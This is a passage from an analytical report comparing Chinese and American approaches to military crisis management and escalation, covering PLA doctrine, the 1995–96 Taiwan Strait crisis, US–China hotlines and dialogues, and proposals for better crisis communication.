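One of these ideas is *zaoshi*, which Johnston translates as "creating inexorable momentum". The aim is to convince an opponent that China is certain to use decisive force unless the opponent backs down. Chinese leaders would do this mainly by showing that they are willing to escalate and that the opponent's threats no longer deter them.

In a territorial dispute, a fairly small incident could lead China's leaders to use force. Chinese officials and analysts implied to Johnston that their leaders might respond differently once an opponent took the "first shot" or threatened China's actual control of territory. The first shot could be a warning shot, or the first use of naval ships where there had been only coast guard vessels. Leaders might then decide that they were no longer managing a crisis and had to establish "escalation dominance", using force to make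 the opponent retreat and describing it as a second strike.

Under the joint principles, leaders should respond in proportion and let the opponent back down without humiliation. *Zaoshi* works by leaving the opponent to choose between retreat and defeat, and an opponent who thinks war is certain may prefer to strike first. But an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations told Johnston in 2011 that *zaoshi* was PLA language, which senior civilian leaders did not use. The concept is therefore better evidence of what officers might recommend than of what leaders would order.

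A broader Chinese concept is "war control" (*zhanzheng kongzhi*), which the PLA's official encyclopedia defines as monitoring and limiting a war, including how it starts, how large and intense it becomes, and what its consequences are. In *Managing Conflict*, written for the American research organisation CNA, Kaufman and Hartnett (2016) examine more than two dozen PLA writings and treat war control as the nearest Chinese equivalent to escalation control.

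War control often involves calming a situation, but Kaufman and Hartnett stress that it is not the same as de-escalation. Its aim is to keep events from moving too fast, or becoming too intense, for one's own side to shape them to its advantage. Johnston adds that a credible threat to escalate can be a way to limit how far a war spreads and how long it lasts. American and Chinese officers could therefore agree that a crisis must be "controlled" while the Americans expected tension to fall and the Chinese expected it to rise to a chosen level and stop there.

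The belief that it is better to fight early than late adds urgency. The Quincy Institute's manual reports that some people in China fear Washington will close off their options before or during a crisis. But Kaufman and Hartnett also found PLA writers advising a country to put off a war until it is ready to win. An officer who believed both ideas would want to choose when to fight, and would get little guidance from either if a crisis came before China was ready.

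### Uncertainty as a deterrent

The first joint principle is clear and constant communication. But some PLA writers on deterrence recommend vagueness, at least at the start, because they think an unsure opponent will be more careful. They write of "tricking" and "confusing" the enemy. Even some Chinese crisis specialists who favour clear signals would sometimes send ambiguous ones to find out how far the other side will go.

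Johnston connects this preference with a common Chinese belief that China is weaker than the United States. A stronger state may overestimate a weaker one that hides its capabilities. Some Chinese theorists argue that crisis principles should constrain weaker states less, because they need more room to manoeuvre. These theorists think a weak state's signals are easy to read, since there are many threats it could never credibly make. Johnston warns that people who reason like this may overestimate how clear their intentions are and underestimate how provocative they look.

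China is much stronger than most of its neighbours, so by the same reasoning it should be more open with them. Johnston pointed this out to PLA officers twice, fifteen years apart, and both times they told him they had never thought about it.

A study from the PLA National Defense University offers a compromise in which leaders generally conceal their intentions but correct an opponent's mistake if it is harming China. That still doesn't establish when to expect a clear signal. Johnston suggests that Chinese leaders may prefer clarity when they care more about showing resolve than about calming a crisis, as they might over territory or after the other side has escalated. If so, Beijing's clearest messages to Washington may be threats.

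### Using one crisis to answer another

Some Chinese specialists go further and treat limited force as a tool of crisis management. Yu Qiaohua of the National Defense University argues that blockades, quarantines and attacks may be useful in a crisis if leaders limit them and let political aims guide them. He calls this "using crisis to respond to crisis". His colleague Wang Yong recommends displays of military power and, sometimes, breaking off diplomatic relations or encouraging divisions on the other side.

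Chen Zhou, lead author of China's defence white papers, gives a technical reason for demonstrations of force. He thinks precise conventional weapons can now provide some of the deterrence that nuclear weapons once did. But conventional weapons, unlike nuclear ones, don't frighten an opponent simply by existing, so a country has to show what they can do. An opponent might find such a demonstration hard to distinguish from the start of an attack.

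Other Chinese specialists are more cautious, and Yu himself warns that using force to bargain can trap a country in a cycle of escalation. Xu Hui, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, lists coercive tactics drawn largely from Alexander George, including limited probes, faits accomplis and tit-for-tat retaliation. Like George, he thinks they work only in quite limited conditions. During a crisis, poor information, irrational decisions and rapid change can lead to escalation.

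Specialists at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argued in 2010 that China could not rely on force as a first resort in a crisis with the United States, because American forces were stronger. They applied this even to Taiwan, where they believed China had more at stake. Their argument has probably lost some of its influence as China's forces have grown, but Yu's and Xu's warnings do not depend on the military balance.

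### Eight ways to send a signal

The 2015 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook, the *Science of Strategy*, lists eight ways to build momentum. Johnston gives them in order, from the least escalatory to the most:

1. State publicly that China is willing to use force.
2. Raise the level of weapons preparations.
3. Display strength through publicised exercises.
4. Redeploy forces.
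5. Raise military alert levels.
6. Attack the opponent's information systems, including by cyberattack.
7. Test weapons and actively disrupt the opponent's military movements.
8. Carry out limited attacks as a warning.

Johnston thinks everything from the fifth step up could be particularly escalatory, because the other side would probably see a dramatic change in Chinese restraint and policy. An American observer would therefore probably start reading the signals as preparation for war at the fifth step, when China raised its alert levels. Some might do so at the fourth, when China moved its forces, since a country also has to do that before a real attack. China would already be attacking something at the sixth step, yet the textbook treats even a limited attack, at the eighth, as a signal.

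Cyberattacks are especially easy to misread. PLA planners expect to use them early in a conflict to confuse the enemy and disrupt its command, so American officers who discovered one might assume a much larger operation was coming. The two militaries also seem to differ on how easily a victim can identify an attacker. PLA specialists tend to think this is very hard, which might encourage them to take risks. Many American specialists are more confident, so they might retaliate against China for a third party's attack.

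Cyber intrusions could worsen a crisis even when they are not meant as signals. Simulations reported in the Quincy Institute's manual suggest that Chinese leaders might not realise how threatening China would look if it gathered intelligence or placed cyber tools inside critical American infrastructure during a crisis. Kaufman and Hartnett found that some PLA writers describe cyber and space warfare as less escalatory than ordinary combat.

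The same problem arises with missiles. Some PLA writing considers firing ballistic missiles as "shots across the bow" of American naval forces. The political scientist Avery Goldstein, whom Johnston cites, thinks this writing underestimates the danger, because American commanders would have a strong reason to respond by attacking the Chinese command and surveillance systems that further missile strikes would depend on.

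Chinese officers could also misread American moves. The textbook ranks a raised alert above a publicised exercise or a redeployment. Chinese leaders have sometimes treated American defensive alerts as escalation, according to the Quincy Institute's manual.

### "Fighting without breaking"

The motto "fighting without breaking" (*dou er bu po*) sets a limit on escalation. Leaders may struggle with an opponent, and even show force if necessary, as long as relations do not collapse into war. Zhang Tuosheng, in *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, lists it with other policies that Chinese leaders adopted after the Cold War, such as following the UN Charter, giving priority to peaceful dialogue and avoiding confrontation. Alongside these policies, the motto is mainly a warning against letting a quarrel go too far.

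Amanda Hsiao, in her collection with colleagues, gives more weight to the fighting. Zhang's article partly supports her, because he lists military action to show credible deterrence among China's long-standing practices. But he also writes that in the ten years before the article, Beijing had begun to send more of its warnings through diplomacy and other non-military means.

Leaders cannot tell from the motto how much fighting a relationship can withstand. Some Chinese specialists expect restraint to come from the related rule that force must serve the "overall situation" (*da ju*), meaning the Communist Party's general political and strategic goals. If the Party wants good relations with a country, the rule should discourage escalation. Johnston points out that it could also encourage escalation, because leaders might accept a military setback if they thought standing up to a stronger power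 would help them in the long run. The prospect of losing a battle would then deter them less than American planners expected.

Chen Xiancai, a Taiwan specialist at Xiamen University, makes the boldest claim for escalation. In a 2018 article, which CSIS translated as *Taiwan Strait Crisis and Risk Management*, he wrote that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict." Kamphausen and Rausch, in their introduction to the volume Kamphausen edited, quote a slightly different version as something that "PRC scholars believe", but they cite only Chen.

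Chen attaches conditions that the short quotation leaves out. Escalation must meet a practical need, and leaders should escalate a crisis only as far as they must to reach the best available position. He also writes that the direct goal of managing a Taiwan crisis is to keep the situation from getting out of control and to preserve good conditions for China's economic reforms, not to achieve unification.

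Chen may not speak for the people who would make the decisions. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, another contributor to the collection by Hsiao and colleagues, questions whether senior PLA officers share the views of civilian scholars. But he thinks Chen's article, which blames the tension in the strait entirely on Taipei and Washington, probably does reflect the attitude that has made official talks so unproductive.

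### The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996

Chen's main example of successful escalation is the crisis that began when Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, received a visa to visit the United States. President Clinton first opposed the visa but approved it under pressure from Congress, according to the Quincy Institute's manual. Beijing saw the visa as a broken promise. According to Zhang, Beijing recalled its ambassador, broke off dialogue with Washington, and held military exercises and missile tests in the Taiwan Strait that summer.

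In March 1996, as Taiwan prepared for a presidential election, Beijing launched more missiles and held large land, sea and air exercises. Hsiao notes that during the crisis it tested missiles about 56 kilometres from Taiwan's two main commercial ports. Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups. Beijing finished its planned exercises, Taiwan cancelled one of its own, and the American ships left quietly. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021), the risk of fighting was greater than in 1989, when the killings around Tiananmen Square badly damaged US–China relations.

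The list in the PLA textbook, published nearly twenty years later, would put Beijing's missile tests at the seventh step and Washington's carriers at the fourth. But the way a government sends a signal can matter as much as the signal's place on a list. Wu describes the advance notice and private assurances that Beijing gave, which may be one reason the tests did not lead to a clash.

Washington held back too, keeping the carriers out of the strait. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, Clinton also refused to invoke a section of the Taiwan Relations Act under which the president informs Congress of a threat to Taiwan and they decide together how to respond.

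#### Why both could claim success

Zhang and Chen both concluded that Beijing's show of force had worked. Chen reports that Taiwan's stock market fell, money left the island and people panicked, which created support there for easing tension. He also argues that the escalation made Washington promise not to support Taiwanese independence.

Chen thinks Beijing controlled the risk by keeping in touch with Washington. The embassies stayed open, talks continued, and Jiang Zemin met Clinton during the United Nations' fiftieth anniversary. Contact was probably less steady than that, since Zhang writes that Beijing at first cut off all dialogue. But the two governments kept some channels open, and neither wanted to fight the other.

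American leaders could draw the opposite lesson from the same events. The carriers arrived, the exercises ended and China did not attack. Swaine found that American leaders see a sudden show of force like this one as a way to prevent war. His finding is evidence of what they took from the crisis, but it is less direct than the Chinese accounts of Beijing's success.

Each government may have taken credit for stopping something that the other had not planned to do. If, as Chen says, Beijing never meant to invade Taiwan, the carriers did not prevent an invasion. Washington may already have had little wish to see Taiwan declare independence, in which case the missiles changed American policy less than Chen believes.

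#### What each did with the lesson

Beijing prepared more seriously for a fight over Taiwan and also tried to make one less likely. Zhang describes steady military preparations and the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which set out when China would use force to stop Taiwanese independence. He also describes Beijing's efforts to get Washington to help restrain Taiwan's leaders.

Chen thinks these efforts had some success. As China grew stronger, American officials worried more about being drawn into a war, and they opposed several moves by Taiwan's leaders towards independence. Chen therefore sees the United States as partly useful in managing Taiwan crises, although he still blames it for causing many of them.

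Beijing has also continued to use displays of force, as it did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. According to the Quincy Institute's manual, China increasingly relies on exercises and other military intimidation around Taiwan. Washington still prefers to move forces quickly in a crisis. It is uncertain how much of this either government learned from the 1996 crisis, because both had used shows of force in the strait long before then.

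If leaders on both sides believe that force made the other side back down in 1996, each may expect it to work again. The manual warns of a "commitment trap", in which they keep testing each other's resolve and make threats they cannot easily take back.

### American doctrine

According to the manual, American military doctrine, like China's, stresses taking the initiative in a crisis or conflict. The manual also says that both sides tend to believe they can control escalation in certain high-stakes disputes, because each thinks it has stronger resolve or better forces. It adds that leaders within each country probably don't all share these beliefs.

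American commanders prefer to move important forces into position quickly, so that they can respond in a range of ways or deter an attack. This gives a president more choices and reassures allies. But it also gives Chinese leaders less time to work out whether the forces are there to deter an attack or to launch one.

American strategists have their own theory of using danger to make an opponent give way. In *Managing Escalation in Northeast Asia*, published in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Manzo (2015) uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "competition in risk-taking" as a framework for managing escalation in conflicts with North Korea and China. In this competition, each side gradually raises the risk of disaster until one decides the risk is no longer worth it.

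Schelling's idea resembles *zaoshi*, but in his contest the opponent gives way for fear of events that neither side can be sure of controlling. *Zaoshi* is supposed to work because the opponent is sure what China will do. A Chinese leader trying to make China's response look certain could therefore face an American leader who was deliberately leaving something to chance.

Part of the contrast between the two countries is in the labels. Chen and Yu openly include escalation in crisis management. American officials are more likely to call such moves deterrence, or what George called coercive diplomacy, and to use "crisis management" for efforts to calm a crisis. An American reading Chen may therefore be alarmed by a policy that the United States also follows under another name.

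### What PLA writing leaves unsaid

Kaufman and Hartnett found that PLA writers fairly consistently place conflict on a continuum, from crisis through military crisis, armed conflict and local war to total war. This adds to the support the 2020 textbook gives Santoro's similar reading. But the writers do not specify what separates one stage from the next, including when armed conflict becomes war.

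Kaufman and Hartnett consider the middle of this continuum the most dangerous part. In the state that some PLA writers call "quasi-war", armed forces have to both help resolve the crisis and prepare to win a war if one breaks out. Their operations may look like combat even though the countries do not think they are at war. Kaufman and Hartnett found no clear indication of how an outsider could tell which purpose an operation served.

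Several PLA texts accept limited military action at this stage to "clarify the situation" or persuade the other side to de-escalate. PLA writers also recommend seizing the initiative early in a war by attacking quickly and decisively. An opponent might therefore mistake a small strike that Beijing meant to end a crisis for the start of a large attack. PLA writers balance this with advice to preserve stability and avoid unnecessary escalation, but Kaufman and Hartnett found no discussion of how other countries might see the recommended actions.

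The study separates three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to intensify a conflict, accidental when it results from an error or a mechanical failure, and inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but crosses a line it did not know the opponent had drawn. PLA writers increasingly accept that wars can begin by accident, and some discuss inadvertent escalation in general terms. They do not connect either danger with their own advice, so it is unclear whether they think China's actions could start an unwanted war. Manzo, by contrast, discusses how a conventional conflict between the United States and China could escalate inadvertently and how to prevent it.

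PLA writers also say little about fighting a war for which a country is unprepared, and mostly discuss wars that it chooses to enter. The texts in the study do not address how China would respond if an opponent escalated deliberately, or when China might use nuclear weapons.

The PLA may still have thought about these questions. The texts are public and mostly abstract, and few mention the PLA by name. Kaufman and Hartnett could not tell how far the texts' ideas had entered operational plans, and they did not compare the texts with China's conduct in past crises.

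Outsiders have also had few studies to work from. In a 2017 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Laird wrote that American understanding of the subject had rested largely on work by the RAND Corporation and the analyst Lonnie Henley, and on the 2006 book of US–China case studies. Laird expected the 2016 studies by Johnston and by Kaufman and Hartnett to revise that understanding because they used newer Chinese writing, though that writing is now at least ten years old.

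In her 2023 chapter *Planning for Escalation*, Kaufman was still worried about Chinese optimism. She argues that it could lead to inadvertent escalation when combined with different views of acceptable force and a habit of seeing American actions as proof of hostile intent. She expects Beijing to grow more confident as the PLA improves, and thinks it might even come to believe it could control nuclear escalation.

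Kaufman recommends that the two governments identify actions that each considers unambiguously escalatory. Both may have good reasons to keep some limits vague, since an opponent who knows exactly where a limit is can act just short of it. But they could discuss alerts, cyberattacks and warning shots without revealing every limit, and misunderstandings over these steps would be the most dangerous of any on the Chinese list.

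## Why do hotlines and guardrails keep disappointing Washington?

The American and Chinese militaries already hold talks in which they could discuss alerts, cyberattacks and warning shots. Since the late 1990s their governments have agreed on three hotlines, several regular dialogues and a set of rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. Yet Beijing has suspended talks after quarrels and declined calls at tense moments. American officials want these arrangements most when relations are bad, but Chinese officials tend to see them as a product of good relations, so they withhold them when relations sour.

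### Management or prevention first

American officials want mechanisms that work once a crisis has begun, whoever caused it. They often call these "guardrails", meaning channels and limits that keep a rivalry from turning into a war. If two ships collide, officers need to explain within hours what happened, without waiting for their governments to agree about Taiwan.

Chinese officials want to deal first with what they see as the causes of crises, above all American patrols and surveillance near China and arms sales to Taiwan. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a security conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

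The two governments also take the steps toward an agreement in a different order. Joel Wuthnow observes, in the collection by Hsiao and colleagues, that American negotiators often value concrete confidence-building measures, while Chinese negotiators focus on principles. He expects hotline proposals to carry little weight in the Chinese bureaucracy unless leaders have first reached a political understanding.

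Some Chinese experts sound much more like American ones. In 2021 Zhang Tuosheng called for more dialogue with Washington and attributed the friction to decisions on both sides. Liu Siwei of Sichuan University, writing in 2020 about the Indian border, described a "security dilemma", in which each side's defensive measures alarm the other and provoke a response. Liu wanted new channels to break the cycle. But Amanda Hsiao points out that the Chinese government had shown little interest in discussing crisis management with President Joe Biden's administration.

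### Do safety devices encourage more patrols?

Beijing's best argument is that measures to reduce risk make it easier for the US military to increase its presence near China. Hsiao thinks this belief explains much of Beijing's reluctance. Economists would call the effect Beijing describes moral hazard, in which people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences.

American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones operate near the United States. The risk of a collision may sometimes make a president hesitate to order these operations. Rules and hotlines reduce that risk, so both countries would have fewer accidents, but only Washington would gain the freedom to patrol more often or closer to the coast. Signing rules for the patrols might also make Beijing seem to accept them as normal. On this reasoning, a little danger is useful to China because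 it deters patrols, and reliable rules and hotlines would remove that deterrent.

American officials reply that the patrols are lawful and will continue with or without better communication. The United States holds that any country's forces may operate outside another country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beijing claims a right to restrict foreign military activities much farther out, in its exclusive economic zone. Since neither government is likely to abandon its position soon, American officials see no reason to leave sailors and pilots in more danger in the meantime. They can also cite the naval rules that Washington and Moscow agreed on.

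The 2001 EP-3 collision is a rough test of the Chinese argument. Washington resumed its surveillance flights the following month, so the risk of another collision was probably not preventing many flights. This is only one case, and it does not show whether better rules would lead to more flights.

The moral hazard argument also applies better to some measures than to others. Rules for close encounters could make individual patrols safer and therefore more attractive. A telephone line between the presidents does much less to protect the crew of a surveillance plane, and its main purpose is to keep an accident from escalating. But Beijing has refused high-level calls as well as talks on maritime safety, so moral hazard cannot be its only reason.

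China may have more use for naval rules in future, as the Soviet Union did once its fleet had grown. The Quincy Institute's 2024 paper describes a growing Chinese, American and allied presence along Asia's coasts and, increasingly, around the world. As Chinese captains meet foreign warships far from home more often, the benefits of such rules will become less one-sided.

### The record since 1998

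The table lists the main arrangements before 2026.

| Year agreed | Arrangement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Leaders' hotline | Direct calls between the two presidents |
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air |
| 2008 | Defence telephone link | Calls between senior defence officials |
| 2014 | Memorandum on notification | Notice of major military activities |
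| 2014 | Memorandum on rules of behaviour | Safe conduct when ships or aircraft meet |
| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Contact on cybercrime and related matters |
| 2017 | Joint Staff Dialogue Mechanism | Talks between the two joint staffs; later disbanded |
| 2019 | Crisis Communication Working Group | Talks on communicating in a crisis |

The Quincy Institute's paper describes the military agreements as little more than "rules of the road". They are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings during routine activities. They do not help presidents and their advisers, who would make the main decisions in a serious crisis, understand what the other side believes or how it makes decisions.

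Even as rules of the road, the US–China agreements took a long time to develop. The 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow contained rules from the start, but the US–China agreement of 1998 only committed the two militaries to meet and talk. The EP-3 and the Chinese fighter collided in 2001, and the *Impeccable* nearly collided with Chinese vessels in 2009, before the two governments agreed on common rules for encounters in 2014. They added rules for aircraft in 2015. According to Wuthnow, the meetings have been less useful than they might be because participants tend to give presentations on the other side's wrongdoing.

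The military channels have sometimes worked well. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no American attack was coming. Milley told the Senate the following year that intelligence that Chinese leaders feared an attack had prompted the call. Beijing had good reason to answer because it wanted reassurance and had no new American provocation to punish.

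#### Suspension and refusal

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended three military dialogues. Wuthnow identifies them as the maritime talks under the 1998 agreement; the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks, in which officials discuss security problems and plan the year's contacts; and a dialogue between the commanders responsible for each side's forces in the region, which had only been proposed.

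Beijing cut off talks about dangerous encounters in the same month that its exercises made such encounters more likely. This makes more sense if Chinese leaders see the talks as something Washington values more than they do, rather than as a way to prevent accidents. Suspending them then punishes Washington and does China little harm. Washington used the same method after the EP-3 collision.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

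American officials saw this as the kind of moment the defence link was meant for. Chinese officials seem to have regarded a call as a courtesy that Washington had forfeited by using force. Some contact continued despite the refusal, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken met China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later.

American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who replaced Wei in March, then prolonged the break between the defence chiefs. Washington had sanctioned Li for his role in buying Russian weapons, and Beijing cited the sanctions when it refused a formal meeting between him and Austin that June.

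#### Resumption

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume high-level military contacts when they met in California in November 2023, and the suspended dialogues restarted over the following months. In April 2024 Austin spoke to China's new defence minister, Dong Jun. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, describes the call as one of many such conversations while Washington tried to improve relations.

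That November, Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It was the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). This refusal was narrower than the one in 2022, but in both cases Beijing objected to an American policy and withheld a conversation that Washington wanted.

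### The memorandum of September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese statement on the summit filled one page and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

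By 20 November neither government appeared to have announced a signing, despite several opportunities. When the crisis working group met in Washington on 2–3 November, the two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, in a statement carried in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentioned a signed memorandum, nor did the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

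Washington may be responsible for some of the delay. The South China Morning Post reported that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations, according to a Russian news summary, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026). The two sides were reportedly trying to finish before the Shenzhen meeting. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the usual roles were reversed, with Beijing ready for a crisis mechanism and American officials still arguing about it.

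Both governments may have been able to agree to the memorandum partly because its title includes the word "prevention". American officials can take it to mean fewer accidents, and Chinese officials fewer American patrols. The working group has also added "prevention" to the name it had in 2019. This ambiguity lets the two sides start work, but they could still find in the next crisis that they had agreed to different things.

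#### A product of good relations

Events in 2026 fit Wuthnow's observation that principles come first for Beijing. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi describes a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" as a new definition of the relationship. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for it. Chinese military officials present their own meetings as carrying out what the two presidents agreed.

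They used this language again at the maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the two militaries reviewed how they had followed the 2014 rules over the year and discussed topics for 2027. The talks that Beijing suspended in 2022 had resumed, and Chinese officials called the exchange "candid, pragmatic and constructive".

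Meetings justified by an understanding between presidents are vulnerable if that understanding breaks down. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements' emphasis on working-level talks and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last beyond personal diplomacy.

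That effort will be tested when one government does something the other strongly opposes. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan. If Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing's response would show whether it now considers the military talks worth keeping during a quarrel.

### How a message reaches Xi

Even if Chinese leaders want to talk, they may not be able to answer quickly. An American official who calls Beijing may reach someone with no authority to respond. The US defence secretary is in the military chain of command, directly below the president. China's defence minister is not in the equivalent chain and deals largely with foreign militaries. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA.

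Xi also heads the Party and its commissions for foreign affairs and national security. After an incident at sea, the PLA would report through its own hierarchy, while the foreign ministry would report what Washington and other governments were saying. The Party's General Office, which manages the leaders' documents and schedules, would help determine what reached Xi and when. Diplomats would depend on the PLA for facts about its own ships and aircraft, and the reports might well conflict. Leaders would have to reconcile them before agreeing on a reply.

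This concentration of authority has drawbacks. According to Hsiao, Zhang Tuosheng credited China's move towards calmer crisis management partly to better decision-making. Under Mao, a few people made the decisions, but Deng Xiaoping introduced a more collective and institutional process. Hsiao thinks this trend has since reversed. A leader who decides almost alone can act fast once he has made up his mind, but until then his subordinates have little room to act.

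Xi's subordinates may also hesitate to tell him what he needs to know. The Quincy Institute's paper lists this among the general causes of failure in a crisis. It says that fearful officials may block bad news and rival intelligence agencies may keep information from each other. Leaders short of time may also issue crude instructions because their briefings are too simple. Sungmin Cho of the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an American defence institute in Honolulu, writes in the collection by Hsiao and colleagues that few officials would dare give Xi honest feedback about the harm done by China's combative diplomacy. An officer whose pilot had caused a collision would have an even stronger motive to distort the truth. Wu's doubts about the PLA's account of the EP-3 collision suggest that this may have happened in 2001.

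#### The effect of purges

Xi's purges of the PLA have worsened these problems in at least one respect, by removing people whom American officials knew. Li Shangfu lost the post of defence minister in October 2023 after seven months. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Liu had spoken to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in December 2023, when military contacts were resuming, and Zhang had met the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing in August 2024.

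Contact with Americans was already scarce at the top of the PLA. When a new commission took office in October 2022, Wuthnow noted that its members had plenty of operational experience but that few had dealt with US officials. New appointees have to rebuild these relationships, and they have good reason to be careful, because an unauthorised remark to an American could look like disloyalty if they later came under investigation.

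The effect on speed is harder to predict. Frightened officers may refer every question upwards and wait, which would slow a reply. But there may also be fewer senior people to consult, which would speed it up. Outsiders know too little about how Xi handles urgent reports to say which effect is stronger.

The American system has similar weaknesses. The Quincy Institute's paper finds nearly all the general causes of failure in both countries. General Milley's calls to Beijing caused an uproar in the United States when they became public in 2021, and some Republicans accused him of going behind the president's back. That reaction might make an American officer hesitate to offer private reassurance in a future crisis.

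### Silence as a signal and silence as a delay

An unanswered call can therefore mean that Beijing is refusing to talk or that it is not ready to. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused the request, explained why in public, and blamed Washington. After the embassy bombing in 1999, Chinese leaders were also not yet ready to talk.

American officials who mistake delay for hostility may raise alerts or send more ships, which would give Chinese leaders a new grievance to discuss before they reply. Officials may also mistake a deliberate refusal for a technical problem and keep calling, without noticing that Beijing first wants an apology or a change in military activity.

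A few signs may help distinguish a refusal from a delay. A public explanation points to refusal, as does canceling several dialogues at once. Delay is more likely if Chinese diplomats continue to talk elsewhere, ask about the facts or say that a reply will follow. None of these signs is reliable in the first few hours, when commanders may have to decide whether to move forces. A delay can also become a refusal if public anger grows while leaders are still deciding what to say.

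The design of a channel can reduce the problem. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages rather than calls, so leaders had time to read a message, consult their advisers and correct a draft before answering. A written line would suit Beijing's way of deciding better than an early call between presidents. If Beijing acknowledged receiving a message, even briefly, American officials would know that its silence was not caused by a broken link or an absent official. Chinese officials might still withhold the acknowledgement if they wanted Washington to worry.

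### Swaine's remedies

To address different parts of this problem, Swaine's 2026 manual proposes a two-tier dialogue on crises, a private "non-conversation" channel, and guidelines that both governments would endorse.

The case for a new dialogue is that the existing ones are too narrow. Newsroom America reports that at the crisis working group's November 2026 meeting, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia met a PLA senior colonel who is deputy director of a regional bureau. By Beijing's count, it was only the group's fourth meeting. Officials at that level can improve procedures, but they would probably not be present when a president decided whether to move forces.

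The Quincy Institute's 2024 paper recommends permanent and semi-permanent working groups in which important civilian and military officials would learn about each other's aims and practices in a crisis, then record what they agreed in manuals and guidelines. A two-tier dialogue would help most if one tier included people who advise the leaders directly. American participants could learn, for example, how long a Chinese reply normally takes. But Beijing could suspend this dialogue as easily as it suspended earlier ones, and a purge could remove the people who had learned the most.

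A "non-conversation" channel would let the two sides exchange explanations without either government formally speaking. It would be useful before Chinese leaders have agreed on an official line. A trusted person in Beijing could say that a reply was coming, or ask whether an American deployment was a precaution, and nobody would have to defend the exchange in public. The channel would also avoid the objection that Beijing should not reward bad American behaviour with a formal call.

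Such a channel depends on messengers with enough access to know what their leaders think and enough protection to repeat it, and a Chinese official would struggle to have both during a purge. American leaders also have to believe the messengers, and in 1950 they did not believe the Indian ambassador. The governments would have to choose the messengers and use them regularly before a crisis, so that each side knew whose words carried authority.

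Jointly endorsed guidelines are probably the easiest of the three to accept. They would be voluntary, so Beijing could endorse them and still object to American patrols. They would not force anyone to answer a hotline call, but a cautious Chinese official suggesting a quick response could cite a rule that both presidents had approved, such as the one on replying promptly. At present, that official can cite only the recommendation of private experts.

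Wuthnow set three conditions for successful talks: China's new military leaders must support them, both sides must understand how they provoke each other, and both presidents must make the talks a priority. By late 2026 the presidents had given crisis communication at least some priority, but the purges had made the military leaders' support harder to secure. In the public statements from that autumn's talks, neither military gave much sign of accepting a share of the blame. Swaine's dialogue could help the two sides understand how they provoke each other if participants used it to examine their own side's conduct, which the maritime talks have seldom encouraged them to do.

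## How strong is the evidence that the two concepts differ?

Whether more dialogue would help depends on what is wrong. If Beijing and Washington want different things from a crisis, better channels will mainly help each side explain its position more clearly. If they accept much the same principles but often fail to follow them, regular contact, training and better staff work could change how a crisis goes. Specialists have reached both conclusions from similar Chinese writing.

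### Mismatch or shared principles

David Santoro argues in Kamphausen's volume that China approaches military crises in a "fundamentally different" way from the United States, partly because it is a dissatisfied rising power. Amanda Hsiao, in the collection by Hsiao and colleagues, also finds the two governments' ideas of crisis management misaligned, and she thinks Beijing's approach won't resemble Washington's for a long time. Santoro still wants Washington to seek crisis channels, but more to convey positions and intentions than to solve problems.

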